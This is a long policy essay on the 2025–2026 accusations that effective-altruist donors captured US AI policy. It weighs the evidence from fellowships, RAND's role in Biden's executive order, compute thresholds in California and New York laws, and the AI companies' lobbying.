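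The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reached a similar conclusion in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), which described Coxon as someone who had feared AI long before he joined Anthropic and who chose his moment with help from a practised network. Goertzel also thought that Coxon's fear was heartfelt. People who resign in protest often brief a newspaper first, and that does not make their warning false.

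Planning also can't explain why Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared it with two earlier resignations over AI safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. The same donors and nonprofits were active in February, so something else must have changed, and the attack on Hugging Face is the obvious candidate.

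The Review gives no evidence that Amodei knew of Coxon's plans. Coxon had accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so Amodei had reason to respond without prior arrangement. Altman is an even less likely conspirator, since directors with ties to effective altruism had voted to dismiss him in 2023.

The chain also begins with an event that nobody says effective altruists caused. The Review itself concludes that they "manipulated a standalone cybersecurity incident", which describes opportunism rather than a prior plan. Its evidence shows that an organised movement cooperated on a letter and probably on the publicity for a resignation, but not that anyone directed the rest.

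### Subpoenas and official inquiries

Encode had come under pressure from OpenAI the year before. While fighting Musk's lawsuit over its conversion into a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about California's SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk was funding them.

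Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but not the ones about a state law. Resisting a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit, even when it succeeds. However, OpenAI was looking for Musk's influence, not for effective altruism. The Harvard Salient repeats OpenAI's accusation that The Midas Project is a front for Musk, but also presents the group as a product of Harvard's effective altruists. It does not try to reconcile the two stories.

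As far as is publicly known, no federal agency or congressional committee had opened an inquiry into effective altruism's main funders by early December 2026. Senator Cruz's letters of 2024 about borrowed staff and RAND remain the closest thing to one. Investigations of other donors are easy to mistake for it:

- The House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed three nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, over alleged Chinese influence. Zhang (2026), in *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas*, reported that they had until 20 October to comply.
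- Federal prosecutors opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing activists, according to JNS's *Justice Dept launches grand jury probe into Shanghai-based businessman*.
- The House Oversight Committee demanded documents from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a Democratic-leaning group, about payments to social media influencers, as the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Subpoenas Sixteen Thirty Fund Documents Related to Dark Money Operation* explains.

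These cases show that Republicans were willing to investigate nonprofits' donors, which may have worried effective altruists. None of them concerned AI safety.

### The movement's replies and the criticism from the left

In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer wrote that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He also complained that the memo's author had dug up Singer's most controversial views on subjects outside effective altruism without showing that those views had influenced the movement.

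Singer's main defence was the movement's record. GiveWell says donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and it estimates that the money will save more than 340,000 lives, about one for every $7,600. Singer also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering and 35% into longtermist causes, which then included AI safety. He conceded that concern about AI had grown considerably since, so the survey is a poor guide to the movement that Trump's allies were attacking in 2026.

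Singer said that he had never been a doomer and had often criticised other effective altruists for focusing too much on extinction. But he thought that controlling AI had become an immediate problem, and that Trump was making it a partisan issue, as he had with climate change.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP, in the article Khaleej Times carried, that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October as a sign of recovery after the FTX scandal. The movement had no leader, which left Trump's allies free to portray someone as its leader. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought the lack of a leader was good, although it meant that "sometimes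 the story doesn't get told".

The Economist published the most prominent outside defence of effective altruism, an editorial that called it this century's biggest idea, though the paper shared some of the critics' doubts.

From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argued that the administration was hostile to "both effectiveness and altruism", but also that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Bankman-Fried fits that description, since he defended making a fortune by promising to give it away. The accusation fits less well with a pledge under which people on ordinary salaries give a tenth of their income. It is also nearly the opposite of the memo's accusation, which is that effective altruists threaten the technology industry rather than excuse it.

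### The September accord and what followed

On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo revealed the memo, Trump signed an agreement on AI controls with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

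In his essay, Amodei had asked for three things: evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. The accord's outside auditor is a weaker version of the first, and Trump accepted no limit on pace. Still, he signed a safety agreement with the company whose chief executive his allies were calling the face of doomerism, which suggests that the campaign opposed slower development and binding rules more than safety measures in general. The agreement also let him say that he was dealing with the risks he had called a hoax.

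Trump's language softened only briefly. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Five days later The New American reported that he had called people who resist AI "the enemy". Kyrylenko (2026), in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. The New American had helped to spread the story of effective altruists' influence in Washington in 2023, so some of that story's early audience on the right did not support Trump's attack on people who resist AI.

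Despite the campaign, voters supported candidates who wanted AI regulated. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that Tomorrow Together, a political committee that backs such candidates, won all six races it spent money on. Voters in ten states also decided state and local ballot questions about data centres, and chose restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 questions with complete counts. The Center, which has an interest in the result, cautioned that these votes were mostly about noise, electricity bills and the environment, and were weak evidence of how many people feared losing control of AI.

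By early December Trump still opposed a slower pace and binding rules. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he expected some AI measures to pass with votes from both parties, such as protection for employees who report dangers and a requirement to report incidents to Congress. By his count, Democrats had won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

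## Testing the charge: staff and donors

Trump's political adviser wrote in the September 2026 memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Donors who feared AI did pay to train people and place them in Washington, and they published most of the grants. Critics still have to show that these staff moved federal policy away from the public interest, and that officials would have decided differently without them.

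### Matheny's talk and the grants that followed

In June 2017 Jason Matheny ran IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for people like them. He argued that fairly junior staff in the White House budget office weigh in on multi-billion-dollar decisions, so someone with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences a billion dollars in expectation. He added that people could also work from outside government, as contractors or at think tanks. He said the movement was "nowhere near the saturation point" in government and invited anyone who wanted a national security job to contact him.

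A former Defense Department official, whom Fox News did not name, said that Matheny had since been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview". The talk partly supports this. Matheny plainly wanted effective altruists in posts where they could influence decisions, but he talked mostly about disease, engineered viruses and war, and mentioned AI only briefly. The movement also published the transcript on its own website, which is evidence against a plan for infiltration.

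Nineteen months later, Open Philanthropy paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with Matheny as its director. The table's first entry comes from *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The most recent entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant-maker's database.

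| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch, over five years | Good Ventures |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
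| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Its Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including research on China | Good Ventures |
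| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | Testing AI for dangerous capabilities, over three years | Longterm Wiki |

CSET received about $102 million from Open Philanthropy, and RAND received $42 million. CSET could hardly have existed without this money. For comparison, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant to CSET of $275,000 in 2024. RAND is much larger and gets most of its revenue from the federal government, so it did not depend on Open Philanthropy in the same way. But after Matheny became RAND's chief executive, Open Philanthropy showed unusual trust in him by leaving the first six RAND gifts, worth $32 million, to his discretion.

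In its announcement of the 2021 grants, CSET said that experts shaped its research agenda and that the funding freed them from short-term deliverables. It also highlighted the jobs its former staff held at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Open Philanthropy did not have to dictate conclusions, because it had chosen the subject, AI and national security, and a founder whose views it knew.

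### The fellows

In 2022 Open Philanthropy also spent $2.9 million on its own fellowship. The call for applicants offered training, help finding a host office and a full-time post for six or twelve months. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

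The Horizon Institute for Public Service then took over this work. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, published by the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023, describes one- or two-year placements for fellows, mostly with backgrounds in AI and biotechnology. The first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By mid-2025 Horizon counted more than 85 fellows and alumni.

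In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Other fellows worked at the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation. These placements are some evidence against Sriram Krishnan's claim that the movement was allied with the left.

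Some fellows worked on policies that the donors cared about. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) studied how such controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

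Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to the host office. A source close to the institute told the paper that some fellows doubted effective altruism. A few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

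Both accounts can be true. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, but an office with nobody else who understands AI is likely to listen to it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors, says that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

Horizon also describes its donors as ideologically varied, which outsiders cannot check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $17.7 million, or 59% of the total, came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose sponsors do not have to name the people behind each gift. Moskovitz may have supplied much of the rest or none of it.

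### Borrowed staff and the Buchanan documents

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university or nonprofit for two years and extend the loan for up to two more. The agency and the home employer sign an agreement that sets out the person's duties and divides the cost. The home employer can keep paying the salary, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of it. During the loan, the employee must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules.

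The Act does not extend to fellows in congressional offices, although the Washington Examiner wrote that it does. Members of Congress take privately paid fellows under their own ethics rules, so a donor's money can reach a Senate office without any agreement of this kind.

Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) say agencies use the law because they lack experts, especially in science and technology, and call the practice "governing by assignment". Other donors benefited before effective altruists did. The Washington Times (2022), citing Politico, reported that the Federation of American Scientists was funding more than two dozen White House jobs, with money from the investment firm of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Weeks later, Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the White House science office about possible conflicts of interest (Grassley, 2023).

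In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents about Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. After Matheny became a White House official, he hired Buchanan under the Act to help write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, so the documents do not show Open Philanthropy paying a federal official. However, according to the documents, Matheny recruited from a center that he had founded and that Open Philanthropy supported.

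The paper also wrote that the people Matheny hired "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic", mainly chip controls. Anthropic probably wasn't the source of those policies. CSET's researchers had proposed restrictions before the company existed, and Biden's officials imposed the controls more than two years before Anthropic's 2025 letter asking for them to stay in place.

Buchanan told the paper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government. He also said Trump had hired AI experts the same way, which is plausible, but he named none. Agencies do not report these staff loans centrally, so nobody can easily compare the two administrations.

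### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND's part in Biden's 2023 order on AI is the best documented case of the network helping to write policy. In a letter to Matheny, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee website, Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4 of the order. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had helped shape new chip controls and a major order Biden was about to sign.

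RAND's spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in the order, but that RAND researchers provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. This does not contradict Politico's reporting, because officials can ask for expertise and receive it as draft text, and Matheny could describe his staff's work without having done any of it. It is unclear how much of RAND's wording survived in the order.

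Any influence RAND had on the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) would show in Section 4. The section began by giving the standards agency NIST 270 days to write guidance on testing powerful models, and the Energy Department the same time to plan tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It also contained the reports on large training runs, the proposed checks on foreign cloud customers and measures to screen orders for synthetic DNA. RAND and its donors both worked on these subjects. Section 4 also dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which the donors had done little to promote.

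Cruz's strongest evidence was that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, director of RAND's technology and security center, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz did not list the recommendations or the provisions that matched them. The timing also leaves the direction of influence unclear. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, and Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed it. If RAND was already advising on the text, he may have recommended measures he knew were in the draft.

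The network's influence is hard to find elsewhere in the order. Safety and security was only one of the order's eight principles. Another covered competition, and there the White House promised to act against dominant firms that used their control of chips, computing power or data to hold back rivals. Large AI companies would have had no reason to get that promise into the order.

Matheny did have a conflict of interest that deserved more attention. When Biden signed the order, he was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic was one of the few companies that the reporting requirement was likely to cover. Trustees hold no shares. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, so Cruz was out of date when he called him a trustee nine months later. But RAND had advised on the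 order while Matheny was running RAND and serving as a trustee. Even if he took no part, as RAND says, the White House should have sought advice that did not come from an organisation run by an Anthropic trustee.

### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz had a financial interest in Anthropic as a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by then.

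For four years, one man owned part of an AI company and was the main funder of people who advised the government on AI. The objection holds whether or not he wanted to profit. Officials could not easily have known his motives, and an office that accepted a fellow paid with his money had reason to ask about his investments.

Profit is a poor explanation for the network. Open Philanthropy made its $55 million grant to CSET two years before Anthropic existed. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion to charity, about eight times the reported value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, so he was giving away far more than he could have hoped to make from a favourable rule. The RAND and Horizon grants came after the investment, but they continued work he was already funding.

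The transfer removed his personal gain from those shares, but his charity still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers, possibly to groups that want rules Anthropic supports. The transfer also could not affect a closer tie between the grant-maker and the company, Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president.

### From access to effect

Access is only a starting point under Carpenter and Moss's standard, and here it is beyond dispute. People from institutions that Open Philanthropy funded held White House posts, advised on an executive order and worked in congressional offices. Paul Christiano also took a senior technical post at the AI Safety Institute.

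There is also good evidence of intent to influence policy. Matheny publicly recommended doing so, and Open Philanthropy said many of its grants were meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. This does not show an intent to serve a special interest at the public's expense, because people who believe that AI could kill everyone think they are serving the public. Their sincerity does not settle the matter, but critics would have to show that these people wanted much more safety than the public does, and neither Cruz nor the Washington Examiner tried to.

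The action that critics can document is advice, research and some drafting. Its effect is harder to establish, and the best available check is to compare what the network wanted with what it got. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy. They were not a programme that every grantee shared, but they give a fair picture of what a leading funder hoped for. Six of them can be compared with later events:

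| Idea | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A licence to develop frontier models | Neither Biden nor Trump proposed one |
| Required testing of frontier models | Voluntary agreements from 2024 |
| Tracking of large chip clusters | Reports under Biden's order, which Trump revoked |
| Export controls on frontier models | Part of the diffusion rule, which nobody enforced |
| Security features on advanced chips | A Senate bill in 2025 to verify chips' locations |
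| Reports of safety incidents | State laws in California and New York |

Only incident reporting became lasting law, and only in the states. A network that had captured federal policy would have achieved more under a friendly president. The network's ideas advanced furthest when officials wanted the same thing for other reasons. Biden's national security team wanted chip controls against China, which Trump had begun, and those controls outlasted both the order and the diffusion rule. Licensing, the most ambitious idea, had much less support in the security agencies and was never adopted.

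This comparison could miss a subtler effect on how officials regulated AI. The network's researchers had spent years proposing computing power as a way to decide which models and buyers to regulate, and Biden's order, the diffusion rule and SB 53 all used it this way. Other officials might have regulated particular uses of AI instead, as Colorado did. The donors probably did change policy by making the computing-power approach familiar and supplying people who could explain it.

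The Trump administration adopted part of the same approach in May 2026, when it turned to testing frontier models before their release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) called government oversight "long overdue" but objected to relying on laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models. Critics who had wanted Biden to concentrate on harms such as bias could still object to the focus on frontier models. But the officials who chose that focus in 2026 had no wish to please effective altruists, so a network of sympathetic staff isn't needed to explain the choice.

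### Donors' money and industry's money

Critics often compare the donors' grants with the companies' lobbying budgets, or leave out the lobbying altogether. The two kinds of money pay for different things. Lobbying disclosures cover paid contacts with officials and preparation for those contacts, but not most think-tank research. A foundation such as Good Ventures is not allowed to earmark its grants for lobbying.

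Industry spent far more on direct lobbying than AI safety groups did. The two AI safety nonprofits that registered lobbyists in late 2023 spent nearly $200,000 between them in the last quarter of that year. Meta reported $19.3 million for the year, or an average of $4.8 million a quarter, about 24 times as much. Meta also lobbied on many subjects besides AI, and the disclosures do not break down spending by subject, so the true ratio for AI was lower. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most closely linked to the capture charge, were still small lobbyists, reporting about $260,000 and $280,000 respectively for 2023.

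The comparison is different for research and staff. RAND and Horizon together received $27.8 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in 2023, more than Meta spent on lobbying in total, though they could spend the money over several years. Companies also fund think tanks, but no law makes them publish a comparable list of grants. Because the donors publish theirs, their share of the funding may look larger than it was.

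In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If a donor's interest in AI disqualifies a Horizon fellow, these companies' commercial interest should disqualify the fellows they fund. In elections, where super PACs spend most of the money, the two sides' spending was much closer by 2026.

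None of these sums measures influence directly. A single draft paragraph that reaches the right official can matter more than a year of lobbying, and outsiders cannot see the drafts. The documents on Buchanan cover his hiring and pay but not his advice. Biden's White House records do not open to public requests until January 2030, and the law lets a former president keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office, in this case until 2037.

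In September 2024, Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in the order and gave it two weeks to respond. Neither side appears to have published an answer. RAND could settle part of the argument by releasing the text it sent to the White House, so that readers could compare it with section 4 of the order.

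## Testing the charge: company advantage and public opinion

If large AI companies wanted safety rules to keep out competitors, we would expect the rules to burden small companies more than large ones, and the large companies to have supported them. Enough of the rules' text and the companies' lobbying is public to check both points. The claim that donors manufactured distrust of AI is harder to test, but pollsters were asking about AI before most of the campaigning began.

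### Which companies the thresholds reach

Biden's order, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act all use the same figure, 10^26 training operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A real training run might achieve 40% of that, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $175 million.

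Suppose a start-up with 40 employees and $20 million in revenue adapts an open model to draft legal letters. It rents 512 H100s for 30 days, which costs about $920,000. The training run uses about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the threshold. A company on the scale of Meta, which had $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024, would pass the threshold in about a month if it trained on 100,000 H100s.

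| Rule | Threshold | The start-up's duties | Meta's duties above the threshold | Who could change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | 10^26 operations | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | None | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits | A state agency, for operations but not cost |
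| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | None | Published safety plan, incident reports | State legislature |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | None | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and fees | State legislature |

When California's legislature was debating SB 1047, no available model reached the bill's compute threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass the threshold, in February 2025.

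According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also wrote that the law's compute threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which is wrong if Epoch's estimate of Grok-3's training compute is even roughly right.

The harder case is a start-up with rich investors and little revenue that trains a very large model. SB 1047 would have treated it like Meta. Under SB 53, it has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). It must also report serious safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

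Among companies that face the full duties, fixed costs still take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, and Meta would spend 0.003%. A rule could therefore help Google or Meta against a younger rival such as Anthropic, but of the three, Anthropic is the one that supported SB 53.

### Indirect costs and later changes

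Start-ups with no legal duties under SB 1047 could still have lost access to open models because of the bill. Its supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish a model's weights after testing it and reasonably judging the risk acceptable. But companies such as Meta would have had to make that judgment themselves, and might have had to defend it in court.

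SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. That would have made little difference to the legal start-up, which was renting only 512 chips.

According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have covered a start-up for modifying a model only if the start-up used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At the prices above, that many operations would cost about $50 million, so the $10 million threshold would not have mattered until computing became much cheaper.

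SB 53 does not require anyone to withhold a model, so it poses much less of a threat to open release. The law counts later modifications towards a model's total computing power, but does not say clearly whether a start-up that modifies another company's frontier model must also count the original training. New York's law is clearer about companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. They are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

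Opponents were right that a fixed computing threshold covers more models over time. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528 models. One company can train many of these models, so the number of companies covered would grow more slowly.

The objection is strongest against Biden's order, which had no minimum cost or revenue. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's computing threshold, but it could have adjusted the cost threshold only for inflation, according to Inside Global Tech. If renting an H100 cost less than about $1.43 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost under $100 million and fall outside the bill.

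Legislators loosened SB 53 before passing it, though they could still tighten it later. They first added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which was meant to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to a committee analysis, and then raised it to $500 million. California's technology department will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York gave its financial regulator broader power to write rules "as needed", so companies there have more reason to worry about future burdens. However, the large developers pay for the office that enforces New York's law.

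### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta argued that the bill's risk assessments and licensing were too broad. The bill did not require a licence. The institute also reports that Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three industry groups and asked for federal preemption of state laws. Musk's xAI took no public position on SB 53, although Musk had supported SB 1047. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its account of who opposed SB 1047 matches the public record.

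Two industry groups opposed the final version of SB 53, and three more said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that legislators had already narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's legislators also weakened the RAISE Act after pressure from the technology industry.

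Large companies were lobbying for weaker rules and getting them, which is the opposite of what Andreessen described. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state bills to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Some of the changes may have served the public too, such as raising the revenue threshold, which spared smaller companies.

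Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the commercial version of the charge better. A company that already publishes its safety plan gains if the law makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

But this was a small advantage over equally large competitors, far short of a government-protected cartel. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such plans, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law mainly affected these rivals, not start-ups. As compliance deadlines approached, several of them published fuller plans, though the Future of Life Institute complained in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that some lacked numerical thresholds or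 truly independent audits.

### What a licence would have done

The commercial version of the charge is strongest on licensing, which Sam Altman suggested in 2023. A developer would have needed permission to train or release a powerful model, so a slow decision could have ruined a new company. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $6 million a day, so a company whose chips stood idle during a 90-day review would lose $540 million. OpenAI would have faced the same wait for each new model, but it could have kept selling its old ones.

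A licensing office would also need experts to judge applications, and many of the best experts work for the companies that would be applying. Dean Ball, who later drafted Trump's AI Action Plan, warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central regulator could be captured without any corruption. He added that AI threatened the economic interests of lawyers, teachers, doctors and many other established groups. These groups would also have reason to press a regulator to restrict AI.

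It is uncertain how much a licence would add to the existing obstacles. A company that can afford a billion-dollar training run can also afford lawyers, but it may not be able to withstand months of delay. The federal government, California and New York did not adopt a licence, so the best argument for the commercial version of the charge concerns a hypothetical rule.

### Research on how companies influence policy

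Researchers who study corporate influence on AI policy have mostly worried that it will produce weak rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the cost of training. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

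In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, or steered discussion towards the technical details companies understood best. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and industry's influence on academic research in 10. One former congressional staffer said large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. This is close to the cynical explanation of Anthropic's position on SB 53.

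The study has clear limits. The researchers chose some interviewees through personal referrals, spoke to nobody then working at a developer of general-purpose AI, and finished before the fight over SB 1047. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which received money from Open Philanthropy. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by Andreessen and his firm but also one by Altman.

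In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, civil society groups and governments cited more research and legal sources.

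The researchers concluded that public comments alone offered little evidence that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. But the study could not cover private meetings, and counting citations does not show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

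Other writers think even sincere safety campaigners make regulatory capture easier. The R Street Institute argues that campaigners can persuade officials to focus on potential harms, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules in the industry's favor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that officials who know little about AI will turn to the dominant companies for advice. Both dangers are real, but in California and New York the industry used its influence mainly to reduce its own obligations.

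### The accusers' own interests

David Sacks had a financial interest in AI policy while he was helping to make it. Federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of the holdings that might cause a conflict.

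The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His filings classed most of these companies as software or hardware businesses, although the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. The waivers made his work lawful while he kept a financial interest in the outcome.

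Sacks's conflict was more direct than Dustin Moskovitz's because Sacks was an official and helped decide which of Biden's AI policies to keep. But his investments alone do not prove he made those decisions for profit.

Andreessen Horowitz's interests are wider than its defence of "little tech" suggests. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which the frontier laws cover or could soon cover, and in Mistral, a French company that publishes open models. It has also backed Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, young companies with billions of dollars and, at first, almost no revenue. SB 1047 could have imposed all its duties on companies like these, while SB 53 gives them much lighter ones.

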